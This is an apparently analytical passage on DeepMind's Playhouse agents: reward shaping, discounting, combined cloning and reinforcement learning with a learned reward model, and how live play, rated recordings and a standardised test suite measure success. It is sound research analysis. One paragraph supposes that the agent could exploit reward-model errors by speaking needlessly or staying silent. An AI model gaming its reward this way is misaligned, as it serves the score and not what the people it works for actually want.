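The part in brackets is shaping in the sense of Ng and colleagues, with the utility as the potential. The other part gives the agent a reward of 4% of its current utility at every step. Apart from effects at the end of an episode, the best policy is therefore the same as if the agent received only this second part. Setting the final utility to zero, as Grześ recommends for shaping, would have been a mistake here, because the last step would have taken back everything the agent had gained, with no separate reward for success to make up for it.

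Later robotics projects have usually had such a separate reward. Nie and colleagues added the discounted change in predicted progress to a reward from the environment for completing the task. In *Robo-Dopamine*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn that careless use of progress rewards creates a "semantic trap", in which an agent pursues high rewards for intermediate steps at the expense of the task. They used reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged. One of their policies went from almost no success to a 95% success rate within 150 attempts, or about an hour of robot time.

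This is good advice when there is a way to detect that the task is done. The Playhouse team had programmed checks for only six simple tasks, so for the rest it had no true reward to add the shaping to.

### A horizon of about seven seconds

A common measure of how far ahead an agent with discount factor $\gamma$ looks is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 25 decisions for $\gamma = 0.96$. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* gives MIA's rate as 3.75 decisions a second, so 25 decisions take about 6.7 seconds. Neither paper reports this figure in seconds, which assumes that the new agent kept MIA's rate and that the discount applies once per decision.

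Under the same assumptions, a reward 4.5 seconds away has half its full weight, one 10 seconds away has 22%, and one 20 seconds away has about 5%. In the recordings used to train MIA, an instruction took 39 seconds on average. At the start of an instruction that long, the reward for completing it would have about 0.3% of its full weight.

The agent can still learn long tasks because the utility should also rise along the way, when the agent enters the right room or picks up the right object. But raters placed only one mark every 21 seconds on average, so even the next rewarded event is often beyond the horizon. On a long walk through the house, cloning probably has to keep the agent moving in the right direction until it is close enough for the reward to have much influence.

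A short horizon also favors quick gains over larger, slower ones. If one action raises the utility by 1 immediately and another raises it by 3 after 40 decisions, or about 11 seconds, the second is worth only 0.59 after discounting, so the agent should choose the first. The effect is worse for tasks that require lowering the utility before raising it. If the reward model subtracts 1 point when the agent removes a book from a tower, and rebuilding the tower takes ten seconds, the finished tower must add more than 4.6 points to outweigh the loss.

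The paper doesn't explain the choice of 0.96. Rewards far in the future depend on many other actions and on chance, so leaving them out probably makes it easier to tell whether a particular action helped. A short horizon also fits the marks, since raters judged local progress rather than the outcome of the whole episode.

### Imitating and practising at once

The team took an agent trained by cloning and trained it further on recordings and practice at the same time. They called the result the *BC+RL agent*, for behavioural cloning and reinforcement learning. It used the cloned agent's network plus a *value function*, which estimates the discounted reward the agent can expect from its current situation.

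Many computers, called *actors*, supplied the experience, and a *learner* updated the network. Some actors read recorded episodes between two people, while others ran setter replay with a copy of the agent. Each update combined 96 sequences from the recordings with 96 from the replays. Each sequence had 50 steps, or about 13 seconds at MIA's rate, so one update used roughly 43 minutes of play.

The training objective is a weighted sum of seven parts:

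| Part | Weight |
|---|---|
| Cloning of movement | 1 |
| Cloning of language | 5 |
| Matching images with instructions | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning of movement | 0.5 |
| Reinforcement learning of language | 0.1 |
| Accuracy of the value function | 1 |
| Penalty for changing when the agent speaks | 0.001 |

The cloning losses apply to the recorded half of each batch. They keep the agent from forgetting what it learned from people while it trains on the new reward, and they keep its behaviour close to what the reward model can score reliably. The matching exercise also uses the recordings.

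Reinforcement learning applies to the replayed half. It makes an action more probable if the action leads to more reward than the value function predicted, and less probable if it leads to less. If the value function predicts 0.5 when the agent is standing in front of the duck, and the agent goes on to collect 0.8, the extra 0.3 makes the action it just took more probable. Without the prediction, training would favour any action the agent took near a duck, because rewards are common there. The value function also estimates the reward that comes after the end of a 50-step sequence.

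The learner keeps changing the network while the actors collect experience, so the actions in a batch come from a slightly outdated policy. The algorithm for these updates, *V-trace*, corrects for this by weighting each action by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, up to a limit. An action that the new policy would choose half as often counts half as much. The limit keeps a few actions with very large ratios from dominating an update.

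Movement and language share the same reward and value function. This is simple, but it makes it harder to tell which one led to a reward. If the agent says "blue" just as it grabs the right object, the rise in utility reinforces both. The low weight on reinforcement learning of language limits the damage from such coincidences.

It may also limit what the agent learns about speaking. The weight on reinforcement learning is half the weight on cloning for movement, but only a fiftieth for language. These weights multiply quantities of different sizes, so they don't measure influence exactly, but the team evidently kept the agent's language much closer to the recordings than its movement. This could be one reason the agent improved less at answering questions than at following instructions, although the paper doesn't test this.

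The last part of the objective penalises the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence* between the current policy and the cloned policy from which training started. The KL divergence measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. The team found that only one component of the policy needed the penalty, the one that decides at each step whether to say something or stay silent. If the cloned agent speaks with probability $p_0$ and the current agent with probability $p$, the divergence is

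$$p\ln\frac{p}{p_0} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-p_0}$$

If the cloned agent would speak 1% of the time in some situation, raising that to 2% gives a divergence of about 0.004, and raising it to 10% gives 0.14. The penalty is therefore almost zero for small adjustments and much higher for large ones.

The paper doesn't say what went wrong without the penalty. Raters had to mark everything the solver said, so speaking tends to change the utility immediately, and immediate changes matter a great deal when the agent's horizon is short. The agent could get more reward by talking needlessly if the reward model scores remarks slightly too high, or avoid losses by never answering if it scores them too low. The agent's choice of words is less vulnerable to these errors because cloning strongly constrains it.

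The remaining settings are conventional. The team used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.0001 and $\beta_1 = 0$, which turns off its averaging of the direction of recent updates. The paper doesn't report results without the continued cloning or with a different discount factor, so the explanations of those choices rest on general experience with such methods.

### Practising with a learned setter

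A setter that can respond would remove the main weakness of setter replay. In 2021 the team had named training setters as an unexplored direction, and pointed out that it would be difficult because the roles in the Playhouse differ and there is no signal for whether a setter has set a good task. When agents learn Go by playing against themselves, both sides have the same role and there is a clear winner.

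For the 2022 paper, the team trained setters by cloning the behaviour of people who gave instructions or asked questions. The setter's network had the same design as the solver's. The team then froze the setter and had new solvers practise with it, still using rewards from the reward model.

A useful setter has to give instructions that make sense, that the solver can carry out in that particular house, and that vary enough to teach it something. The Playroom agent of 2020 had found this hard. When it acted as setter and named an object with a colour, the object was in the room 69% of the time, compared with 87% for people. (People didn't reach 100% partly because they used colour words that the automatic check didn't recognise.)

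Solvers trained with learned setters did as well as solvers trained with setter replay in live evaluation, where people gave the instructions, but significantly worse on the Standardised Test Suite. The team suspected that the hardest situations caused the gap, since this version of the suite came from episodes in which people had tried to challenge the agent. To check, the team tested both kinds of solver on an older set of situations without such challenges, and the two did equally well.

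This supports the team's explanation, but it doesn't show why the solvers struggled with hard instructions. They probably struggled because a cloned setter mostly gives typical instructions. It may rarely ask the solver to line up three red objects from small to big, as one human setter did in the test, and when it does, the house may not contain three red objects. The setter was also frozen and had no reward of its own, so it couldn't learn to give harder tasks as the solver improved.

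The live result is a little disappointing for a different reason. Practice with a responsive partner should have helped most in live play, where people can answer a solver's questions. Either the learned setters didn't respond well enough to provide that practice, or too few live instructions required back-and-forth for the benefit to show in the overall success rate.

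## How people evaluated the agents

Live play and the Standardised Test Suite gave different results for the solvers trained with learned setters. Evaluations of the same agents can differ because the results depend on who chooses the tasks, what the setter does during the attempt, and who decides whether it succeeded. In 2021, *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* stated that none of the team's measures was ideal for research. The cheap ones did not reliably follow human judgment, and live play was expensive and varied each time. The team designed the suite to get closer to human judgment at a lower cost.

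### Predicting what people did

The easiest measure to compute is the log probability an agent assigns to people's actions in recordings it was not trained on. It is the cloning penalty with the sign reversed, so a higher total means better prediction. In the Playhouse, changes to the network that improved this measure could make the agent worse, although log probability tracks model quality fairly well in language modelling.

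One reason is that, as in cloning, an idle step counts as much as a grasp. Suppose a recording has 1,000 steps and the person was idle for 690 of them. If a change to the agent raises the probability it gives to idling on those steps from 95% to 97%, the total log probability rises by 14.4. If the change also lowers the probability of the one grasp from 90% to 1%, the total falls by only 4.5. The score improves even though the agent now almost never picks up the duck.

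The agent's mistakes also don't affect what it sees next in this test. If it turns the wrong way and would have walked into a wardrobe, it still receives the next image that the human solver saw, as if it had turned correctly.

In 2020 the team also tried an automatic measure that let the agent act. The program restored a recorded room, replayed the setter's instruction, and checked whether the agent first lifted the same object as the human solver. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* describes this as useful only for comparing agents during training, because several objects may fit an instruction and many instructions require no lifting. The solver who picked up the blue keyboard next to the magenta table would have failed if the recorded person had lifted the red aeroplane.

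### Scripted checks

The team typically ran 1,000 episodes of each scripted probe task, which needs no human time once a programmer has written the check. But the result depends on how the programmer defines success, which changed the counting scores by up to 30%.

It can also be hard to tell how much skill a score represents. In 2020, the team trained an agent without images for comparison. This blind agent answered 28% of the counting questions correctly, the same as the best agent of that year, so the best agent's score doesn't show that it could count. The correct answers ranged from zero to five, with zero, one and two the most common, so an agent could do reasonably well by guessing a small number. On questions about colour, the best agent scored 57% and the blind one 14%, so the best agent's score there does reflect an ability to see.

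### Rating recorded attempts

The team had people rate recordings to get human judgments quickly. In the 2020 version, the agent acted as solver for two minutes while setter replay supplied the instruction from a held-out episode. Raters watched the episode from the solver's viewpoint, decided whether the agent had succeeded, and if so, marked when. Computers can generate such episodes faster than real time, and raters can skip through them, so the team collected about 10,000 rated episodes for each agent.

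The raters' interface, similar to the one Cabi and colleagues had used for reward sketching, could record a whole curve of progress. The team found that curves took too long to draw and were hard to keep consistent across raters and types of task, so it asked raters only for a spike at the moment of success.

Raters watched only part of each two-minute episode, in a clip that began with the setter's first message and lasted at most 60 seconds. If the solver said something, the clip ended five seconds later, because only its first answer counted. The team based both limits on human play, where over 95% of episodes had ended within those limits. This saved time but made the test stricter for slow agents. An agent that needed 70 seconds to fetch a duck would have failed.

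Raters also judged agents in the role of setter, paired with a solver that did nothing. The instruction had to fit both the prompt and what the setter had seen so far. An agent failed if it asked for a blue teddy bear without looking around, even if the room contained one. When the team's best agent played both roles, raters approved both the setter and the solver in 40% of episodes.

Because a replayed setter can't respond, the team left out two prompts, one for handing something to the setter and one for doing two things in a row. In a few episodes, the replayed setter also got in the agent's way or disturbed objects the agent needed.

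### Live play

In interactive evaluation, a live person replaces the recorded setter. In 2020, human setters received a prompt, gave the agent an instruction, and ended the episode when they were either satisfied with the agent's response or certain that it had failed. Other people then rated recordings of the episodes. The team collected 27,895 such episodes across four agents. The best agent scored two percentage points higher with live setters than with replayed ones, perhaps because a live setter can step out of the agent's way.

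From 2021, the setters reported whether each interaction had succeeded. Nobody else has to watch the interaction again to judge it, and setters know what they meant by the instruction. But a setter can't rewind, and may have been looking elsewhere when the agent knocked something over.

The team wanted agents that people could use, so it treated live human judgment as the measure that ultimately mattered. But *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* describes collecting live interactions as slow and expensive, and they have to take place in real time. If the 27,895 live episodes of 2020 lasted 55 seconds on average, as episodes between two people did, they took about 426 hours of play, or more than 100 hours per agent.

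People may also adapt to their partner and give weaker agents easier tasks. Suppose a strong agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and a weak agent at 75% and 30%. If half of each agent's tasks are hard, the strong agent scores 75% and the weak one 52.5%. If people notice the weak agent struggling and make only a fifth of its tasks hard, its score rises to 66%. The gap shrinks from 22.5 points to 9, although neither agent has changed.

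Setters' habits can also change, so two agents tested half a year apart may have faced different kinds of instruction. Researchers could prevent this by assigning the tasks, but they would lose much of the spontaneity that makes live play worthwhile.

### The Standardised Test Suite

The suite gives every agent the same instructions, which people improvised during recorded play. The team picked *scenarios* from these recordings, each consisting of an instruction and the events leading up to it. In an example from *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, one person asked another to "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow".

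To test an agent on this scenario, the program rebuilds the house and replays the original episode up to the instruction. During the replay, the agent can't act, but it receives the images and conversation from the solver's side. This helps an agent with a memory, because the pillow may be in a room that the solver visited a minute earlier. Without the replay, the agent would have to search for things that the human solver had already seen.

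After the instruction, the agent takes control of the solver and the setter does nothing more. The program records what happens. One agent in the example found the pillow and touched the correct candle with it. In two failed attempts, an agent picked up the yellow candle instead of the pillow, and touched a cushion instead of the candle.

The agent continues from each scenario ten times. Because it samples its actions, it may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A rater watches each recording and marks it as a success or a failure. The agent's score is its percentage of successes, and the team ranks agents by score.

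*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* used a suite of 162 scenarios and recorded ten attempts at each, giving 1,620 recordings per agent. Attempts at the same scenario tend to go alike, so the recordings are not independent tests. A score of 70% would have a margin of error of about 2 points either way if all the recordings were independent, and about 7 points if an agent always succeeded or always failed at a given scenario, since there would then be only 162 tests.

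Comparisons between agents should be more precise than this suggests, because every agent faces the same scenarios. If one scenario contains an unusually awkward candle, it affects all the agents, so its effect largely cancels out. In live play, only some agents may encounter that candle. Researchers can also use a single scenario to identify what an agent can't do, although ten attempts give only a rough estimate of its success rate.

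The 162 scenarios came from episodes in which people had tried to challenge imitation-trained agents. A harder test leaves more room for strong agents to differ, but these instructions probably target the weaknesses of imitation. An agent trained in another way could do better on them partly because its weaknesses lie elsewhere. Live play is a useful check on this because the setters there gave ordinary instructions.

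### Which measures agree with live play

The team tested the cheaper measures by ranking a set of agents with each one and comparing the order with the order from live play. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which for $n$ agents without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between agent $i$'s positions in the two rankings. The value is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

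With five agents, swapping the first with the second and the third with the fourth gives $\sum_i d_i^2 = 4$ and a correlation of 0.8. If the best agent in live play instead comes fourth, and the three behind it each move up one place, the sum is 12 and the correlation is 0.4. A team that relied on the second ranking would probably discard its best agent.

*Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports a correlation of 0.81 between the suite and live play. Log probability and the scripted probe tasks both agreed less well with live play, so the suite is the best substitute of the three. The 0.81 is harder to judge because live play is itself a noisy measure and may overrate weak agents. Even a perfect measure of skill would not correlate perfectly with it, and where the suite and live play rank agents differently, the suite may be right.

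A rank correlation also depends on which agents are compared. Almost any sensible test can separate an agent that ignores language from one that follows most instructions. Researchers usually face the much harder task of choosing between two versions that differ by a few points, and a high correlation across a wide range of agents is little evidence that a test can do this.

The suite is also faster than live play, which needs a person present throughout. With the suite, an agent continues from the scenarios offline, and people spend time only on rating. Speed matters because if every evaluation needs many hours of live play, researchers will test only the few agents they already believe in, which they will have picked using less reliable measures.

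### How reliable the raters were

All of these figures depend on raters recognising success. In 2020 the team had several people rate some of the same recordings and measured how often an individual rating matched the majority. The main text of *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* gives 88% for episodes with human solvers and 92% for episodes with human setters. A table in the appendix swaps the two figures, so it is unclear which belongs to which group.

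Raters can easily agree with a majority because their own verdicts help form it. Three raters who tossed coins would be unanimous a quarter of the time, and two of the three would match the majority the rest of the time, so their agreement with it would average 75%. The real raters' 88% is much better than that, but not as close to perfect as it looks.

Some disagreement is unavoidable, since people differ on how close an object has to be to count as near. Other disagreement comes from misreading an instruction or not paying attention. The team did not try to separate the two.

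Simple agreement between raters can also mislead because most human attempts succeed. Raters approved 93% of the human instruction-following episodes in the 2020 data, so a rater who approved everything without watching would agree with 93% of those verdicts. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging the percentage of real successes the rater approves and the percentage of real failures the rater rejects. The rater who approves everything gets 100% and 0%, for a balanced accuracy of 50%.

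*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* reports that additional human ratings had an average balanced accuracy of about 90% across recordings of people and agents. Rating errors affect scores in a predictable way. If raters get 90% of both successes and failures right, an agent with a true success rate of $p$ will receive a measured rate of

$$0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$$

A perfect agent would score 90%. Two agents with true success rates of 70% and 80% would score 66% and 74%, so the gap between them would shrink by a fifth. More recordings don't correct this, because they reduce only random error. The agents' ranking stays correct as long as raters make the same kinds of mistake with each agent. They may not if one agent's successes are tidier than another's, since a clean placement is easier to recognise than a duck left half off the shelf.

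### Average people and experts

People fail some of these tasks too, so a low human score can reflect players' failures as well as raters' mistakes. Under the formula above, players who actually succeeded 80% of the time would score only 74%. Raters would reject 26% of the attempts, 18% correctly and 8% by mistake.

Players can fail through haste, misreading or clumsiness. The contractors who played in 2020 earned a fixed hourly rate regardless of success, so they were not necessarily trying to get a perfect score.

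Anyone who claims that an agent has reached human level therefore needs to specify which humans. Suppose average players succeed at 75% of the tasks in a test and experts at nearly all. An agent that scored 75% would equal the average player but fail far more often than an expert. DeepMind reported that an agent built towers better than people. The agent succeeded 72% of the time, and the people succeeded 61% of the time under the same kind of test. That result doesn't show whether the agent would beat a skilled player who was trying hard.

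The human score also depends heavily on the protocol. In live play, MIA succeeded a little over 70% of the time, which was 75% of the human rate, so human solvers succeeded about 94% of the time. On the scripted positioning test of 2020, people scored only 65%. The tasks may explain part of the difference, but a live setter can also accept a result that a programmed rule would reject, and can clear up a misunderstanding before the solver goes wrong. An agent with 90% of the human score would succeed about 85% of the time in live play, but less than 60% on the positioning test.

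Even expert players can get low scores. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) describes SIMA, a later DeepMind agent that follows instructions in commercial video games. Judges scored expert players on a set of tasks in the space game No Man's Sky without knowing that they were watching people. The experts succeeded only 60% of the time, compared with 34% for the agent and 11% for a version of the agent that received no instructions. Some experts apparently failed because they did something unnecessary first, such as opening the starship menu when told to recharge a mining beam.

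That 60% reflects the strictness of the judging as much as the players' ability. According to the paper, 100% may be unattainable because judges disagree about ambiguous tasks. Its successor, *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), took its human scores from experienced players who had the same time limits as the agent. Experienced players make the comparison more demanding than average players would, and the equal limits rule out extra time as an explanation for any difference in scores.

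### What the suite cannot test

Like setter replay, the suite works only where a program can restore an exact state. Many video games allow something similar, and the SIMA Team starts its evaluations from saved checkpoints that are absent from the training data. In a real kitchen, someone would have to put every cup back before each of the ten attempts, and the robot still would not remember what had happened before the instruction.

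The inactive setter is a more serious limitation for agents that are supposed to interact. A solver that asks which ball the setter meant gets an answer in live play but not on the suite, so an agent that guesses is more likely to succeed than one that waits for a reply. The suite also can't test whether an agent accepts a correction halfway through a task or notices that the setter has changed their mind. It measures how well an agent carries out a single request, so the team still needed live play to measure how well the agent cooperates.

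People also have to rate every new agent. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* compares the suite's purpose with that of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that helped drive progress in image recognition. People labelled those photographs once, and a program can score any number of new systems against the labels. A Playhouse agent produces new behaviour each time, so earlier ratings don't apply to it. The team hoped to automate the ratings, and early experiments suggested they might be able to.

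The team published the method but not the recorded scenarios or the tools for running them. Other researchers can build their own suite, but they can't test their agents on the same situations or check the correlation of 0.81, which the team measured only on agents it had built.

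## How much the agents improved

The BC+RL agent beat the cloned agent on every measure the team used, and both agents used essentially the same network of 71 million parameters. The size of the improvement varied by test, and some tests are more informative about the reward model than others.

### Modelled reward and programmed checks

The modelled reward started at the cloned agent's level and rose by similar amounts on practice and held-out episodes. Because training aimed to raise this reward, the rise is weak evidence that people would approve of the result.

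The scripted probe tasks are a more independent test, because neither the agent nor its reward model had learned from the programmed checks. In one of them, "Position", the agent must put one named object next to another. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the agent's success rate on this task had stopped rising with further cloning, but adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled it.

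The agent that continued with cloning is a control that rules out longer training as the only reason the BC+RL agent improved. The control is not exact, because the BC+RL agent saw twice as much experience per update.

The BC+RL agent beat the cloned agent on all six scripted tasks: bringing two objects within a metre of each other, going to an object, lifting one, naming a colour, counting, and saying whether something exists. It had learned from a model of people's judgments of improvised tasks, with no explicit reward for bringing objects that close together, but the improvement carried over to instructions that a program had written from a template.

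### Hard instructions in recorded situations

People rated the BC+RL agent's attempts at the Standardised Test Suite as successful significantly more often than the cloned agent's. The suite's 162 scenarios were deliberately hard. One setter asked for "a triangle with white objects near to white furniture in the living room", and another typed "Hit the vehicle with the animal".

The BC+RL agent also beat a cloned agent with 165 million parameters, more than twice its size. This is a demanding comparison because larger networks had reliably improved cloned agents in live play and, as *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports, on the suite.

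Larger agents run more slowly, which limits their use in the Playhouse. According to *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, many of the team's agents ran at about half the speed needed for live play, and its largest, which also had 165 million parameters, was too slow to evaluate live. Reinforcement learning improved the agent more than doubling the size of its network did, and didn't make it slower to run. But training it this way required a second network to supply the reward, a simulator to practise in, and five million human marks.

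### Live play

In live evaluation, the BC+RL agent succeeded 89% of the time, significantly more often than the cloned agent. The paper gives this as 93% of the human rate in some places and 92% in others, and DeepMind's post gives 92%. These ratios imply that human solvers succeeded in about 96% or 97% of interactions.

The gap between the agent and people looks larger when expressed as failures. The agent failed at 11% of instructions and people at about 4%, a roughly threefold difference. If each attempt were independent, the agent would complete a session of four instructions without a failure 63% of the time, and a person would do so about 85% of the time.

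The 89% figure is probably quite precise. The team's live evaluations averaged about 2,200 episodes per agent and 3.5 instructions per episode, or roughly 7,700 instructions per agent. If the final agent's evaluation was of typical size and the instructions were independent, the margin of error would be less than one percentage point. Instructions from the same setter are not fully independent, so the true margin is somewhat wider.

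The proper baseline for measuring the gain from reinforcement learning is the cloned agent of 2022. Comparing the 89% with the "over 70%" that MIA achieved in 2021 would credit reinforcement learning with other improvements as well. The 2022 cloned agent had more parameters than MIA and a deeper transformer. The team had also spent months using the test suite to improve its cloned agents, and the 2022 agent had gained from at least some of that work. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports a 24% increase in the suite's score from such changes, before the team published any results with the learned reward.

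The live gap may also understate the difference between the agents, because setters tend to give weaker agents easier instructions, which would have raised the cloned agent's score.

DeepMind also described agents doing things the researchers had not anticipated, such as building a row of objects in two alternating colours or fetching an object similar to one the user was holding. It gave no success rate for these examples, but they show what people came up with when they weren't limited to a list of tasks.

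### Faster as well as more successful

The BC+RL agent also finished tasks sooner, both in the recorded situations and in live play. In live play, the difference was clearer when it followed instructions than when it answered questions.

The paper shows this with curves of the percentage of tasks completed by each point in time. These curves depend on both speed and success rate. Suppose two agents take equally long over the tasks they complete, but one completes 80% of its tasks and the other 60%. The first agent's curve will be higher throughout, although it is no faster. The paper separately states that the BC+RL agent needed less time to succeed. That agent presumably completed some difficult tasks that the cloned agent failed. Difficult tasks tend to take longer, so one might have expected its average time to rise.

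The likely cause is discounting, which favours rewards that come sooner. The cloned agent learned from recordings that contained long pauses, and nothing in its training discouraged it from reproducing them.

### An agent trained on the programmed checks

The team trained another agent with cloning and reinforcement learning, but took its rewards from the checks for the six scripted tasks. This agent did well on those six tasks but scored poorly on the 162 human instructions.

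This comparison shows what would have happened if the team had relied on rewards it could program instead of human judgments. Judged on the scripted tasks alone, the programmed rewards would have looked like a success. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* had warned a year earlier that if the flaws of programmed checks carried over into a reward, the agent's behaviour would become less robust and less natural.

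The team's explanation was that the agent presumably could not generalise from six tasks to the variety of things people ask for. The suite's instructions make this believable. By a loose count, only about a fifth of them, such as "Lift boat in pantry" and "What is the color of rack?", would suit a programmed check. The rest include requests for circles, towers and rows sorted by size, and a request to throw a mirror out of the playroom.

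The two agents differed in what they practised as well as in how they were judged, so the result doesn't show that programmed rewards are bad in themselves. The BC+RL agent practised on a huge variety of recorded human instructions, while the other had six templates. The team could not easily have separated the two factors, because giving the second agent the same variety would have required a programmed check for every instruction people had improvised.

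Later work at Google DeepMind suggests that the variety of tasks matters a great deal. The SIMA Team trained its 2025 agent by reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks, but with many more of them. It placed people in random game states and asked them to suggest several tasks that a player could complete from there. It added more by running its checks over recordings of human play to find moments where someone had achieved a goal. It dropped any task that a person could not finish in time. People still supplied most of the tasks, although a program decided whether the agent had succeeded.

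### Larger networks

The team trained agents with 5, 18, 71 and 165 million parameters, varying the depth of the network that processes images and the width of the transformer and memory. At each size, it trained a cloned agent and a BC+RL agent and tested both on the suite and on two scripted tasks, Position and naming an object's colour.

The BC+RL agent did better than the cloned agent at all four sizes, and it improved with each increase in size. The method could therefore produce a better agent than the 71-million-parameter one. Larger networks predictably improve supervised learning when there is enough data, but researchers had seen this in online reinforcement learning only in narrow settings, so the team had not assumed that size would help here.

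The experiment can't show why the larger agents were better, because the reward model grew along with the agent. A 165-million-parameter agent learned from a 165-million-parameter reward model, and both started from a cloned network of that size. The larger agents may have been better because they could represent better policies, or because their reward models made fewer mistakes. To find out, the team could have trained a small agent with the large reward model and a large agent with the small one. If most of the benefit came from the reward model, one could train a small, fast agent with a large reward model, since the agent doesn't need the reward model after training.

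The paper doesn't state how many times the team trained each agent, so one lucky run could explain any single difference. But each of the four sizes required new training runs, and if reinforcement learning made no difference, the BC+RL agent would lead at all four sizes on a given test only one time in 16. Together with the consistent results on other tests, this makes luck an unlikely explanation for the overall improvement.

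### Why movement improved more than answers

Reinforcement learning helped significantly more with movement than with language. Agents trained in 2020 with a completely different reward, which came from a discriminator, had shown the same pattern.

The low weight the team gave to reinforcement learning of language may be part of the reason, but there are others. A solver that has to move a duck makes hundreds of decisions, and practice can improve its route, grip and timing. To name the colour of a chair, it mainly has to find the chair and see it correctly. If it gets the colour wrong, trying different answers helps only when the reward model doesn't make the same mistake.

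Agents may also have had less room to improve on questions. In the first version of the test suite, the team's best cloned agent was already very good at yes/no questions, while most agents were bad at arranging objects. Even an agent without vision, which could only guess, did reasonably well on questions, but it failed almost completely at following instructions. Part of an agent's score on questions therefore doesn't depend on the skills that training is supposed to improve.

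The team suggested borrowing ideas from research on dialogue agents, which had used reinforcement learning from human feedback on text alone. The team did not test any of these explanations.

### Two rounds of tower building

The general BC+RL agent went through one cycle of marking and training. To see whether more cycles would help, the team chose one type of task, building towers.

The process began with the cloned agent. Setters were prompted to ask it for a tower and added their own details, such as which objects to use or where to build. The team collected 55,000 of these episodes, had raters mark them, and trained a reward model on the marks. They then used this reward model to train a first BC+RL agent.

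For the second round, setters gave tower instructions to the new agent, which produced another 66,000 episodes for raters to mark. The team trained a new reward model on the marks from both rounds and used it to train another agent. To compare the agents, it made a separate version of the Standardised Test Suite with held-out tower episodes. DeepMind published the success rates:

| Solver | Marked tower episodes used for its reward model | Success |
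|---|---|---|
| Cloned agent | None | 28% |
| BC+RL agent, round one | 55,000 | 57% |
| BC+RL agent, round two | 121,000 | 72% |
| People | | 61% |

The gain fell from 29 points in the first round to 15 in the second, but the share of failures removed fell less. The first round removed 40% of the cloned agent's failures, and the second removed 35% of those that were left. Two rounds are too few to predict the effect of a third.

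In both rounds, the agent and the reward model started from the weights of the cloned agent. The second agent's advantage therefore came from the new marks, not from the first round of reinforcement learning.

It is less clear why the new marks helped. They covered the behaviour of an improved agent, which matters if a reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what raters have seen, but they also more than doubled the amount of data. The team could have separated these effects by collecting another 66,000 episodes with the original cloned agent and training a reward model on those instead. If that had worked as well, the team would not have needed to collect more human data with the improved agent.

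The two rounds took a lot of time for one type of task. If the tower episodes lasted five minutes like the others, they added up to about 10,000 hours of play, plus the raters' time. The general agent's reward model, which had to handle anything people might ask, used only three times as many episodes.

### Better than people at towers

After the second round, the agent built towers more successfully than the people did. The method began by training the agent to copy people, and that cloning alone had reached less than half the human success rate.

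The human score is lower than one might expect for such a simple task, and lack of skill is probably only part of the reason. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reviews 100 human episodes from the first test suite that raters had marked as failures. In 25, the player had not attempted the task. Another 19 were imprecise, 13 ran out of time, and two involved trouble with the controls. The remaining 41 were due to the rating. Raters had marked 11 successes as failures by mistake, and the other 30 involved strict raters or ambiguous answers.

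If people failed at building towers for the same reasons, and in the same proportions, as in that review, about ten of the 39 percentage points of human failure would come from people who never started. Excluding them would raise the human score to about 68%, much closer to the agent's 72%. This estimate is rough because towers differ from the tasks in that review, but it suggests that some of the agent's lead came from always making an attempt.

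The agent and the people may also have failed for different reasons. The SIMA Team found that people in its game tasks more often failed because they ran out of time, while its agent more often failed because it explored badly. The team cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from direct comparisons, and also measured how well people did without the time limit. Doing the same for towers would show whether the agent builds better or only starts sooner. On the first test suite, average players scored about 73% and experts close to 100%, so skilled players might well beat the agent at towers too.

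The result is also narrow, because the agent learned from a reward model trained on tower episodes and the paper doesn't report how well it did on other tasks. A different agent scored 89% in live play, which was still below the human rate. DeepMind wrote that it could create agents that outperformed people on average at "some types of complex instructions", but towers were the only example with published numbers.

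The team also tried a question-answering task called "Name objects", but the paper's sentence introducing these preliminary experiments is missing its main verb and the result. The sentence links the missing result to the generally larger gains on instructions than on questions, so repeated rounds probably helped less on this task, or not at all. The only published evidence that the cycle can be repeated comes from a movement task.

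### What the comparisons isolate

Unlike the cloned agent, the BC+RL agent learned from a reward model, practised in the simulator, and benefited from a large amount of additional human work. The results show that this combination is better than cloning alone, but not how much each part contributed.

Practice could account for much of the gain. In 2020, practice against the discriminator, with setter replay, raised raters' approval by 20 points without any human judgments of success. The 2022 paper doesn't include an agent trained this way in the Playhouse, so it is unclear how much better a reward model trained on five million marks was than a reward that needed none.

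The marks clearly mattered to some extent, because practice alone doesn't explain the results. The agent trained with the autoregressive reward model was significantly weaker than the one trained with the IBT model, although both used the same marks and the same kind of practice. The agent trained on programmed checks also had practice and a reward, but it did badly on human instructions.

The team could have used the additional human work to record more demonstrations, which might have helped the agents more. Raters marked 364,690 episodes, while MIA had learned from 275,676. Some of the marked episodes showed two people playing, but the team also had to record many new ones with agents. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* had found that MIA kept improving as its dataset grew, and concluded that it probably still had too little data. The plateau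 on the Position task shows that further training on the same recordings had stopped helping, but new recordings might still have helped.

The team could also have trained agents to imitate the co-pilots' corrections and the stretches that raters had marked as progress. This would have used much of the same human effort without reinforcement learning, and the gains that Zhai and colleagues later got on robots suggest that it would have been a strong alternative.

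The improvement appeared in people's live judgments, in ratings of recordings and in programmed checks, so these missing experiments cast little doubt on it. But they matter to someone deciding whether to build such a reward model, because the alternatives are simpler.

Outside researchers can't repeat the human evaluations of 2022 because DeepMind did not release the Playhouse, the recordings or the annotation tools. The SIMA Team still trains and tests agents in the Playhouse, but it measures success there with programmed checks, so its results don't replicate those evaluations.

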